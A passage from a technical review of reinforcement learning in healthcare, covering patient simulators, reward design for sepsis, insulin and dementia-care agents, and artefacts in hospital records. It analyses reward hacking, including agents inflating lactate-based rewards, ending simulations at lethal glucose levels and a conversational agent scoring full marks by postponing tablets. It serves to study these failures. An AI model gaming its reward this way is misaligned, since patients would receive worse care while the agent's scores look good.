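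*One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) measured the variation within people by fitting the model to 47 individual patients, who ate dinner, breakfast and lunch during 23-hour stays. Insulin sensitivity changed during the day in every patient but followed no common pattern. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) added such changes to the simulator, along with the overnight rise in glucose. Researchers who wanted to test an algorithm over a simulated month also had to add day-to-day variation.

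The standard simulator also leaves out much of what patients do. Its user specifies the meals, and exercise has no effect on glucose, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients subjected to aerobic physical activity* points out. Resalat and colleagues used data from 20 patients to build a different virtual population that includes exercise. *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator* (Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2018) connected the UVA/Padova equations to other modules, including a model of how patients check their glucose and decide on treatment. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino, 2020) then let the size and timing of meals vary. These habits can also differ between patients, so an algorithm that suits someone who eats at regular hours may fail for someone with the same physiology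 who often skips lunch.

### MedGym's separate model for each patient

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate simulator to each sepsis patient, using records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. The simulators track six measurements, including blood oxygen, lactate and urine output, under three treatments: oxygen, vasopressors and fluids. Each simulator combines simple physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them. It predicts the patient's condition after any interval rather than in fixed four-hour steps.

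The study has 770 patient models in seven cohorts of 110. Within each cohort, the researchers gave pairs of models the same recorded states and treatments, compared their predictions for the next step, and grouped patients whose models made similar predictions into ten clusters of 11. They held out one patient per cluster, 70 in all. For each cluster, they ran the other ten patients' models under many treatments and trained a cluster model on the results. They also trained a population model for each cohort in the same way, using all 100 of its training patients.

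The researchers trained one policy on each kind of model and tested each policy on the held-out patient's own simulator. They measured organ failure with an adapted SOFA score, in which higher scores are worse. The results below are for policies that act at fixed intervals.

| Policy trained on | SOFA score after 96 hours | Patients with a lower score than under the population policy | Time with lactate below the safety limit |
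|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | 5.63 | 91.4% | 97% |
| The cluster model | 6.61 | 71.4% | 91% |
| The population model | 7.34 | – | 89% |

Training on similar patients recovered about 43% of the advantage of training on the patient's own model. When the policies could also choose how long to wait between interventions, the cluster policy still beat the population policy on organ failure (6.55 against 7.28), but not on lactate. The cluster policy also did worse than the population policy with conservative Q-learning, one of the algorithms that learned from a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

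The comparison also favours the individual policy because it is trained and tested on the same simulator, so any simulator error it exploits in training also improves its test result. Wang and colleagues therefore present the individual result as an upper limit on the benefit of personalisation. Even the cluster policy depends on information a hospital would not have at admission, since they used the held-out patient's full record to choose the cluster.

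### The patient or the noise

Each of these individual models has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, but the example patient's record in the paper covers only 130 hours. Taking all six measurements every hour would give 780 readings, and the actual number is lower because laboratory results are much less frequent. The researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last value forward. A large network can still predict well if its training keeps it simple, and MedGym's physiological equations and penalty on abrupt changes are meant to do this, but a close fit to the record doesn't show that they succeed. For the example patient, the individual model's normalised squared error was 0.314, compared with 0.784 for the cluster model and 0.846 for the population model. However, the individual model was scored on the same record it was trained on, while the other two were trained without that patient's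 data.

In a fairer check, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the first 70% of that patient's record and predicted the rest. They report that the predictions still followed the main trends, but this was one patient, and the paper reports no such test for most of the 770 models. If 110 patients had identical physiology and different measurement noise, fitting each record separately would still produce 110 different simulators, and a policy trained on one simulator would probably still beat the population policy when tested on that simulator. MedGym's results therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from real differences between patients.

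A patient's own average becomes a better guide than the population average only after enough doses have been measured. Suppose the true rise in blood pressure after a standard dose varies between patients with a standard deviation of $\tau = 2$ mmHg, and each measured rise differs from that patient's true value by random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 6$ mmHg. After $n$ doses, the patient's own average has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the population average has a typical error of $\tau$. With four doses these errors are 3 and 2 mmHg, so the population average would be a better guide than the patient's own data alone. The errors are equal at nine doses, and after that the patient's own average is more accurate.

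Combining them does better than either. The best weight on the patient's own average is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

with the rest on the population average. After four doses $w$ is 0.31 and the typical error falls to about 1.7. Visentin and colleagues followed the same principle with their 47 diabetes patients, using the simulator's population distribution as a starting point and letting each patient's measurements adjust it. MedGym's individual models share no parameters, so they cannot borrow from other patients in this way.

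More measurements won't help estimate a treatment's effect on a patient if the treatment never changes. If a patient never received vasopressors, their record contains no direct information about how they would respond, so the individual model has to rely on assumptions. Makers of some health-app testbeds ask experts to set such effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with recorded patients cannot establish what a different treatment would have done, and they do not present MedGym as a validated digital twin.

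### PerSim and shared factors

Agarwal, Alomar and colleagues (2021), in *PerSim*, had earlier proposed a way to build a simulator for each individual from a single record per person. Their method resembles a film recommendation system, which predicts a viewer's rating of an unseen film from a few numbers that describe the viewer's taste and a few that describe the film. PerSim adds a third set of numbers for the action. It predicts the $d$-th measurement in the next state of individual $n$ as

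$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} u_\ell(n)\, v_\ell(s, d)\, w_\ell(a),$$

where $r$ is the number of shared factors. One neural network computes $v$ from the state and another computes $w$ from the action, and both learn from everyone's records. Only the $r$ numbers $u_1(n), \ldots, u_r(n)$ belong to the individual, so a short record has much less to determine than in MedGym.

A standard test problem, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, fits this form exactly with three factors. Agarwal and colleagues gave each simulated car a different gravity $g_n$. If $x$ is the car's position, $y$ its velocity and $a$ the acceleration applied, its next velocity is

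$$y - g_n\cos(3x) + a.$$

The hidden parameter is gravity, which multiplies a term that has the same form for every car. Once a model has learned the rest of the rule from the other cars, it can infer one car's gravity from a few moments of that car's movement. PerSim did this without any information that gravity differed between cars, and the numbers it learned for each car corresponded closely to gravity.

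The cars differ in how they roll down the hill but respond identically to the accelerator. In medicine, the most important difference between patients is often how they respond to treatment. PerSim's general formula can represent this difference because it multiplies $u$ and $w$, but the data must contain suitable combinations of patient, state and treatment. The known guarantees cover cases where these combinations appear at random or in regular blocks, whereas clinicians choose treatments for medical reasons. Agarwal and colleagues used a patient with lymphoma to motivate the method but tested it only on simulated cars, poles and running robots.

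### How rare patients disappear

Sharing data also makes a patient with little data of their own resemble the majority. Suppose a drug adds 3 points of survival for 98% of patients and takes away 20 points from the other 2%. The average effect is a gain of about 2.5 points, so a model fitted to averages would show a small benefit and no harm. Clustering may not separate out the small group. MedGym's clusters are all the same size, so two patients with an unusual response would share a cluster with at least nine others.

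An agent's training cohort may contain no rare patients even if the simulator includes them. If 5% of people belong to some group and the developer draws ten virtual patients at random, the chance that none belongs to it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 100 virtual patients, it falls to 0.6%. Small cohorts are common. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests an insulin controller based on reinforcement learning on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. These patients come from an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator that has only 30 patients. The commercial version in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* has 33.

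Developers sometimes deliberately remove unusual patients. Random draws can give a virtual patient a combination of constants that no living person could have, so Dalla Man and colleagues added filters to the 2013 version. One filter excludes any patient beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average patient, using a distance measure that accounts for how the constants normally vary together. It also removes realistic patients who are far from average, and they may be the ones for whom a standard dose is most dangerous.

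A larger sample cannot add a group that was missing from the original distribution. For example, insulin requirements change during pregnancy, and drawing more virtual adults from the distribution behind the UVA/Padova simulator's standard cohort would not produce these changes. Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity, describes a project to add them to the simulator using data from pregnant patients.

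## What the simulator rewards

Adding pregnant patients to a simulator improves its predictions for them, but the agent's goal in treating them still depends on the reward developers choose. If that reward differs from what patients and clinicians want (a reward gap), a policy can earn as much reward with real patients as with simulated ones and still treat the real patients badly.

A transition error is a separate fault, in which the goal is right but the simulator predicts the wrong outcome. Let $\tilde R$ be the simulator's reward and $R$ a score for what people want, on the same scale. Let $\hat V$ be a policy's average total with simulated patients and $V$ its average total with real ones. Then

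$$\hat V^{\pi}_{\tilde R} - V^{\pi}_{R} = \underbrace{\hat V^{\pi}_{\tilde R} - V^{\pi}_{\tilde R}}_{\text{transition error}} + \underbrace{V^{\pi}_{\tilde R} - V^{\pi}_{R}}_{\text{reward gap}}.$$

Better equations or more informative records can shrink the transition error, but they do nothing about a badly chosen goal.

A clinician who reads simulated cases can often tell whether the prediction or the reward is at fault. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, looked for patients for whom a learned sepsis policy recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or the model predicted surprisingly good outcomes, then compared each simulated course with the real hospital course. Some simulated patients left hospital without first coming off vasopressors. Clinicians want patients to go home, so the error was in the prediction, not the goal. The reward would have been at fault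 if the simulator had given full reward for a believable course that left the patient alive but on permanent dialysis.

### Survival and organ failure

The simplest sepsis reward, described at the start, depends only on whether the patient lives. One version sets $r_T = 15$ for survival and $r_T = -15$ for death at the last step, $T$.

A reward based only on survival measures the outcome that matters most to nearly everyone, and an agent can't easily earn it without helping the patient. But it leaves out side effects, days in intensive care, cost and the survivor's later quality of life. The agent will therefore accept any burden for even the smallest gain in survival. If two doses give the same survival, it has no reason to choose the gentler one.

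Because this reward arrives only at the end, many researchers add rewards at each step. The usual basis is the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing) and adds up the ratings. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, combine the final 15 points with a widely used step reward,

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}\left[\Delta S = 0,\ S_{t+1} > 0\right] - 0.125\,\Delta S - 2\tanh(\Delta L),$$

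where $\Delta S$ is the change in SOFA and $\Delta L$ the change in lactate. The small first term applies when SOFA stays at the same value above zero. The function $\tanh$ is close to $\Delta L$ for small changes and never goes beyond 1 in either direction.

If lactate is in mmol/L, these weights mean that a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 1.52, about as much as a rise of 12 SOFA points. In practice, this organ-failure reward mostly rewards lowering lactate, and it can reverse the ranking of two treatments. The numbers below are invented.

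| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA at 0, 4 and 8 hours | 10, 8, 6 | 10, 10, 9 |
| Lactate at 0, 4 and 8 hours | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3.5 |
| Survival | 70% | 74% |
| Average reward for survival alone | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Step rewards | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Total with step rewards | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Each step on treatment A earns the agent 0.25 for the fall in SOFA and 1.52 for the fall in lactate. An agent rewarded only for survival chooses B, while an agent that also receives the step rewards chooses A, and 4 more patients in every 100 die. If the lactate weight were 0.5 instead of 2, B would again have the higher total reward, by about 0.3, so the choice of treatment depends on a weight that researchers tune.

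The formula can also reward an agent for letting lactate rise and then bringing it back down. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The agent loses only 2.0 for the jump, because $\tanh$ limits the penalty, but gains 6.1 for the slow fall. Lactate is back where it started, yet the agent has gained 4.1, as much as it would from 14 extra percentage points of survival. If a simulated patient's lactate responds this way to withholding treatment and then restoring it, training will favour doing so. Wu and colleagues, who trained SepsisAgent with a reward of the same form, chose $\tanh$ to stop the step rewards from outweighing the final outcome, but it limits only the reward for each step, not the total.

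The SOFA term has no such loophole, because rises and falls in the score cancel exactly, but it has other faults. The standard score adds points for vasopressors, so stopping a high dose can lower SOFA by 3 even if blood pressure then falls too low. SOFA also moves in jumps. A fall in the platelet count from 101 to 99 (thousand per microlitre) adds a point, while a much worse fall from 99 to 51 adds none. *TECM* (2025) replaces these jumps with smooth curves. Wang and colleagues also use a smoothed score in MedGym, with a penalty for vasopressors to discourage needlessly aggressive treatment. The smooth versions give an agent credit for small improvements, but they still measure short-term organ function, and a patient may care more about being able to live at home a year later.

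Extra penalties can also be too strong. Wu and colleagues deduct 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, breaking a guideline increases the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points, ignoring step rewards. The penalty protects simulated patients from reckless doses. But it also means the agent can improve on usual care only where the guidelines leave a choice, even though weaknesses in the guidelines were part of the reason for building such agents.

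### Blood glucose

An agent that controls insulin gets feedback every few minutes, so its reward can depend on the current glucose reading, $g$. One common choice is the Magni risk function, with the constants given in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025):

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\left[3.5506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2.$$

The risk is zero near a glucose level of 139 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. A dangerously low reading of 50 and a reading of 400 both have a risk of about 56. A reading of 180, the top of the usual target range, has a risk of only 3.5.

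*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) set the reward to the negative of a blood glucose risk score, so an agent could only lose points, and it stopped losing them when the simulation ended. The simulation ended when glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, values that would kill a real patient. An agent could therefore lose fewer points by driving glucose to an extreme than by continuing treatment. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty of 100,000 for ending the simulation that way.

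Large penalties also have drawbacks. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) deducts 15,000 when predicted glucose falls to 39 or below, which pushes the agent towards very cautious insulin doses. It uses a different risk function, developed by Kovatchev, in which risk is lowest at a reading of about 112. On that scale, the penalty equals the combined risk of roughly 670 readings of 250, so an agent may leave glucose high for days to avoid a small chance of a severe low.

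A reward that matches the clinical target exactly can be hard to learn from. Clinicians often judge glucose control by time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared several rewards with clinical measures on recorded days and found that the Magni reward was among those that tracked time in range least closely. A reward for each reading in range matched time in range by construction, but agents trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals because a fall from 300 to 250 mg/dL earned no reward.

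None of these rewards account for the burden of treatment on the patient. An agent that recommends ten injections a day scores as well as one that achieves the same glucose curve with four. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the agent for each insulin dose and each meal it recommends, and gives a bonus for good glucose only when the agent has not intervened. Because this encourages the agent to do nothing, the paper adds a penalty for inaction when glucose is clearly high. It also penalizes doses that are too close together and sets daily limits on interventions.

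In an early experiment on reward design, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on a proxy reward, which is easier to measure or optimise than the real goal, and scored them on a separate "true" reward. One of its four settings extended the UVA/Padova simulator. The agent saw the last four hours of glucose and insulin and set a dose every five minutes. The proxy measured glycaemic risk but left out cost. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, based on \$1,350 for an emergency visit for low glucose and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin.

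Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the agent's neural network. Larger networks achieved lower risk but gave more insulin, and at these prices their treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so an extra ten units a day would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one visit every 14 months. The true score fell steadily as networks grew, while in some of the other settings it dropped suddenly when a larger network learned a different strategy.

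The larger networks did worse only if cost is the patient's real goal. A patient with good insurance would probably prefer the treatment those networks chose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the task with the roles reversed, taking health risk as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. An obvious way for an agent to minimise that cost is to give too little insulin. The simulator can't show which version is right, because that depends on what a particular patient values and can afford.

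Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why a reasonable proxy can fail. They call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward under some existing policy, such as usual care. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the existing policy did. The correlation holds in situations the existing policy reaches, but training moves the agent into others. For example, a fall in lactate may be a good sign under usual care because it usually follows effective treatment, but an agent can find a way to lower lactate without treating the patient effectively. Checking the reward against hospital records would not reveal this problem, because clinicians chose the treatments in those records.

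### Grading conversations

A conversation produces no measurement, such as a lactate value, that can be scored, so developers often ask a second language model to grade the transcript, as in ResidencyRL. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, combine such a grader with scores from the simulated patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, trains an agent to care for people with dementia who are confused, for example about whether they have already taken their tablets. A language model, DemMA, plays the patient. At each turn it writes a reply and adds labels for behaviour, such as crying or pushing the caregiver away.

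Fixed rules turn the labels into a distress level $D_t$ and a resistance level $R_t$, each from 0 to 3. The agent's rewards at each turn are the falls in these levels,

$$r^D_t = D_{t-1} - D_t, \qquad r^R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t.$$

Rewarding the change avoids penalizing an agent for meeting a patient who was already upset. Over a conversation, the changes add up to the first level minus the last, so an agent can't gain by upsetting patients and then calming them. In training, however, Song and colleagues replace the raw values with rankings among ten attempts at the same conversation, and they acknowledge that this makes the guarantee only approximate.

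After each conversation, a grader fills in checklists. The one for progress is

$$R^{\text{goal}} = \max\left(0, \min\left(8, \textstyle\sum_i p_i c_i\right)\right),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the conversation meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the number of points. The agent earns 2 points for addressing the confusion early, 3 for progress towards the care task, 1 for not repeating the same correction and 2 for a safe ending, and loses points for drifting off topic or leaving the patient distressed. Other checklists cover respectful communication and the patient's final state. A separate check flags serious safety violations, which no amount of reward elsewhere can offset.

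The progress criterion also accepts an agreement to do the task at a specific later time, so an agent could earn all 8 points by politely putting off the tablets in every conversation. The final-state checklist gives full marks for resistance if the caregiver didn't attempt care near the end. The grader has no record of whether the patient took the tablets the next day. Medical interviews allow similar shortcuts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can raise its average score by asking fewer questions or choosing a broadly aggressive treatment that suits common cases, without learning to gather evidence.

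Song and colleagues compared their rule-based distress and resistance levels with human ratings. Three people with caregiving or clinical experience rated 300 patient turns. Their majority rating matched the automatic level exactly in 78.6% of turns for distress and 81.2% for resistance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.71 for distress and 0.74 for resistance. The automatic levels are therefore similar to experienced people's ratings of the simulated patient's behaviour.

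Improvement in the simulator correlated moderately with other ratings. Falls in distress had a rank correlation of 0.62 with scores on PACES, a checklist adapted from a British medical examination, and 0.58 with human preferences between conversations. The figures for resistance were 0.55 and 0.51. The PACES result is less independent than it looks, because another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the scores, and one item covers whether the patient's distress escalated, which is close to what the reward measures.

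The human preferences are better evidence than the checklists, since people can object to things the checklists omit. Human raters and the automatic evaluation picked opposite winners in only 6% of 400 comparisons. In those cases, the automatic evaluation tended to favour explicit care strategies and safety, while people sometimes preferred a more natural reply.

The trained agent scored 0.82 for quality of care, against 0.74 for the best competing training method, and committed safety violations in 2.1% of conversations instead of 7.6%. These tests all used conversations with DemMA. They support using the reward to measure what happened in a transcript, but they don't test whether the same words would calm a real person with dementia. If they would not, that would be a transition error, which agreement about the labels could not detect. Song and colleagues intend the system for research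 and caregiver training, and rule out clinical use.

### Who should write the reward

Healthcare has no natural reward signal like the score that a game's rules supply. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that reward engineering is therefore the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical data recorded over time. They draw practical guidelines from case studies and call for a change in research culture so that researchers benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right.

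There is good evidence that the choice of reward matters. *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* reports that results from more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset varied so much with the evaluation method and the problem definition, including the reward, that random policies sometimes beat trained ones. *medR* (2026) adds that clinical researchers have no guidelines for designing effective rewards and, unlike roboticists, can't test a reward by letting an agent explore. Reward design is not the only bottleneck, though. In the fluid example, the agent was rewarded for survival and still chose the treatment that killed more patients. A better reward would not have helped, because the simulator modeled the treatment's effects incorrectly.

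Others would rather infer the reward than write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) makes the case for inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from clinicians' recorded choices and looks for a reward $R$ that would explain them. If $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy, the reward should satisfy

$$V^{\pi_b}_R \ge V^{\pi}_R \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi.$$

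An agent then trains on that reward. This is appealing because clinicians' choices may reveal things they weigh but never write down, such as how much discomfort a frail patient can stand.

The same survey notes that experts differ in ability and make mistakes. It presents this mainly as a weakness of copying their actions directly, and suggests that an inferred reward could lead to a better policy than theirs. To find that policy, the algorithm has to separate what clinicians wanted from their mistakes. If most clinicians give too much fluid out of habit, their records look the same as those of clinicians who value giving fluid. The inequality can't distinguish the two, since even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how clinicians err.

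Inferring a reward from clinicians' decisions also depends on the simulator. If clinicians avoid a high dose because it damages the kidneys, but the simulator omits kidney damage, the algorithm can explain their caution only as a penalty on the dose itself. An agent trained on that reward would avoid the dose even in patients already on permanent dialysis, who have little kidney function left to lose.

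Researchers often combine inference with hand-written rewards. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) infers safety limits from past treatment but keeps a hand-written SOFA reward. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) aims to infer clinicians' intentions in sepsis, but still uses death and dangerous blood pressures as stand-ins for the reward. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2020), Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez instead use past practice to narrow the choice of reward. For weaning patients off ventilators, they consider only rewards whose policies do not perform too differently from past care and can be evaluated confidently from existing records. This excludes unreasonable policies, but may also exclude a reward that would lead to a large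 improvement.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns a reward from clinicians' written notes and compares it, using the same training method, with rewards based on survival, on SOFA and lactate, and on an early-warning score. Policies trained on the notes-based reward were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, and with mortality similar to that under survival-based rewards. These results come from past records, so they do not show that the learned reward would help new patients. Sukovic and Radanovic instead reward decisions that hold up when two agents debate whether the evidence justifies them.

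Clinicians' choices and notes are at best indirect evidence of what patients want. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* trains an insulin policy on patients' preferences about how it should behave, which could capture burdens that a glucose formula misses. In the experiments, though, the researchers generated these preferences with functions they had written.

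## Traces left by how the data were collected

Hospital records capture clinicians' decisions as well as patients' physiology, so those decisions affect both the predictions of a simulator built from the records and any reward inferred from them.

Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, trained networks on the records of 35,239 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict, among other things, who would need vasopressors in the next 24 hours. Given one patient who would need them and one who would not, a network picked the right patient 81% of the time from measurements alone, and 93% when it also had data on earlier treatments. Part of that gain is probably because clinicians tend to continue a drug they have started.

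A data-collection artefact is a pattern in records that comes from how, when or why people recorded the data, not from the patient's condition. An agent trained on such patterns can mistake them for treatment effects.

### Treatment goes to the sickest patients

In the same records, patients who received antibiotics or vasopressors died more often than patients who did not. Huang and colleagues attribute this to *confounding by indication*: clinicians treat sicker patients earlier. The invented figures below show how much this can distort a simulator's predictions.

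| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe patients | 80 patients, 50% survive | 20 patients, 40% survive |
| 100 mild patients | 20 patients, 95% survive | 80 patients, 90% survive |
| All 200 patients | 59% survive | 80% survive |

The drug helps both groups, but 80 of the 100 treated patients are severe cases, so only 40 + 19 = 59 of them survive, compared with 8 + 72 = 80 of the untreated. A simulator that ignores severity would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 21 percentage points. An agent trained in it would treat no one, with a predicted survival rate of 80%. The actual rate would be 65%, compared with 69.5% under the clinicians and 72.5% if everyone received the drug. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the fluid example, where clinicians gave large volumes to the stronger patients.

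If the record includes severity, $z$, a developer can correct the error by working out survival within each group and then averaging over the whole population:

$$\Pr(\text{survival if everyone receives } a) = \sum_z \Pr(z)\,\Pr(\text{survival} \mid a, z).$$

This gives the right answers, 72.5% survival with treatment and 65% without. But a rough measure of severity is not enough. Suppose a score puts each patient in the right severity group 80% of the time, whether or not they receive treatment. Adjusting for that score gives 62.6% survival with treatment and 76.0% without, so the drug still looks harmful. Even with a score that is right 95% of the time, the figures are 68.9% and 69.0%, and the drug appears to have no benefit. SOFA and lactate are rough measures, because a clinician at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and confused. If nobody recorded what the clinicians saw,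 the data can at best place bounds on the treatment's effect.

Sepsis agents have shown signs of this problem. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained agents on 7,956 patients. Physicians commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors, but the agents rarely recommended this. An agent would behave this way if it had learned from the records that heavy treatment is associated with death. The agents were also five to seven times as likely as physicians to choose vasopressors for patients with a SOFA score below 5. Confounding by indication explains this less well, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the agents were extrapolating to treatments physicians seldom gave such patients.

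Earlier treatment can confound the data too. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid are less likely to be given more, and they are also more likely to do badly, for instance because fluid has collected in their lungs. If the state leaves out past doses, it hides this difference between patients, and giving more fluid appears to improve outcomes. When Lu and colleagues removed treatment history from the state, their agent recommended vasopressors at every time point. Its average doses rose to 1.6 to 1.8 times their earlier level for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluids. They point out that three earlier sepsis agents had left this history out.

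### Tests ordered because someone was worried

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *informative missingness* for cases where the absence of a measurement gives information about the patient. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have high lactate. Clinicians order the test for 90% of these patients, because they look ill, and for 20% of the other 80, which makes 18 + 16 = 34 tests. Before anyone reads the results, a tested patient has a 53% chance of high lactate, and an untested patient has a 3% chance.

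A simulator that supplies a lactate value at every step discards the information about whether a clinician ordered the test. In the records, patients who had the test died more often than patients who did not. A simulator may treat testing as a cause of these deaths rather than a sign that a clinician suspected severe illness. It will then predict that more patients live when nobody orders the test, and an agent that can order tests will learn to stop ordering it.

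Xu and colleagues designed their patient simulator, medDreamer, to preserve the gaps in measurements. At each step, the network receives each measurement's value, whether it was actually taken, and the time since the last one. If a nurse measured lactate at 8:00 and not at noon, the entry for 16:00 records an interval of eight hours. Training penalizes only errors on measured values, so the network isn't trained to reproduce filled-in ones. Xu and colleagues report mortality reductions of 11.19% and 5.83% relative to clinicians, but they trained and tested on past records, so no patient has been treated on the recommendations of medDreamer's policy.

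### Filling in missing values

Most sepsis studies fill the gaps before training begins. In a typical procedure, Huang and colleagues divide each stay into four-hour blocks and average the readings within each block. If a block has no reading, they carry the last value forward for a limited time, which is longer for stable quantities such as weight. If less than 5% of a variable's values are missing, they fill the remaining gaps by linear interpolation. If more are missing, they use values from similar patients, and they drop any variable with more than 80% missing. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a simpler method, which carries the last value forward and otherwise inserts the median. *Missingness as Stability* (2019) noted that few reinforcement learning papers that carry values forward mention using the missingness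 itself as information.

The rule for filling in missing values can change the reward. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2 at 8:00 and 6 at 16:00, with no test at noon. Carrying the last value forward gives 2 at noon, so lactate appears to stay flat and then rise by 4. Linear interpolation gives 4, so lactate appears to rise by 2 twice. With the widely used step reward $-2\tanh(\Delta L)$, the agent loses 2.0 under the first rule and 3.9 under the second. The first rule also places the whole deterioration after noon, so a simulator will tend to attribute it to whatever dose the patient received then.

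Linear interpolation also makes the value filled in for noon depend on a later test, so an agent trains on information it will not have at the bedside. Huang and colleagues keep this leak small by interpolating only variables with few gaps.

A filled-in value also looks as certain as a measured one. In *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025) keep several plausible values for each missing one and let the agent learn from all of them. Their preliminary evidence comes from an artificial grid world, so it is unclear how much the method would help with patients. Nor is it clear how much a sepsis policy depends on the rule used to fill in missing values. Lu and colleagues varied five other choices in their agent, but carried the last value forward in every version.

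Patients who recover quickly go home, so their later values are missing and the later steps of a dataset over-represent patients who are still ill. A simulator that only counts what happened on the second day will make that day look more dangerous than it would be for a typical patient. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) addresses this problem in sepsis records that cover the first 48 hours. One remedy it examines gives more weight to patients who stayed but resemble those who left.

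### Irregular times in fixed steps

A clinician may change a vasopressor dose three times in an hour and then leave it unchanged all night, but reinforcement learning usually needs steps of equal length. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only the four-hour steps that the AI Clinician made standard.

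Long time steps can put cause and effect in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 mmHg at 8:00 and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 8:30. The readings at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 are 70, 72 and 71. If these four readings are averaged into one time step, the result is 67, above the usual threshold of 65 for shock. The record then shows a patient with adequate blood pressure who received a vasopressor for no apparent reason. The drug's main benefit is recorded as part of the patient's state before the decision, so the simulator cannot attribute it to the drug.

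Lu and colleagues avoid this by ending a block at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next one. They say this is necessary but rarely done in reinforcement learning. Sun and Tang pair the measurements from one block with the treatment in the following block. This also ensures that the measurements come before the treatment, but with four-hour blocks the latest reading may be nearly four hours old when the treatment happens.

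Both methods rely on the recorded times, so neither can correct a wrong one. If a nurse starts a drug at 11:50 and enters it at 12:10, the entry falls in the next block, and blood pressure seems to rise before the treatment. Recording systems also differ in how much detail they store. Lu and colleagues used only admissions from 2008 to 2012, when the hospital's newer software stored treatments in finer detail.

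The length of the time step can change what an agent recommends. When Lu and colleagues lengthened it from one hour to four, their agent recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluids alone 34% less often. When they used a different but equally reasonable network to summarise the patient's history, the longer step mainly increased fluid recommendations, and the agent recommended the highest fluid doses more than twice as often. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because vasopressor recommendations also varied when the researchers retrained the same agent from a different random start.

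Neither result shows which time step is better for patients. Sun and Tang tried to find out by training policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. They estimated each policy's results by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment matched it. A score of 100 means that everyone survives, and the clinicians scored 94.1. On hourly data, the one-hour policy scored 95.8, the two-hour policy 96.3 and the eight-hour policy 93.3. The four-hour policy scored 97.6, but too few patients matched it for Sun and Tang to rely on that score. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9.

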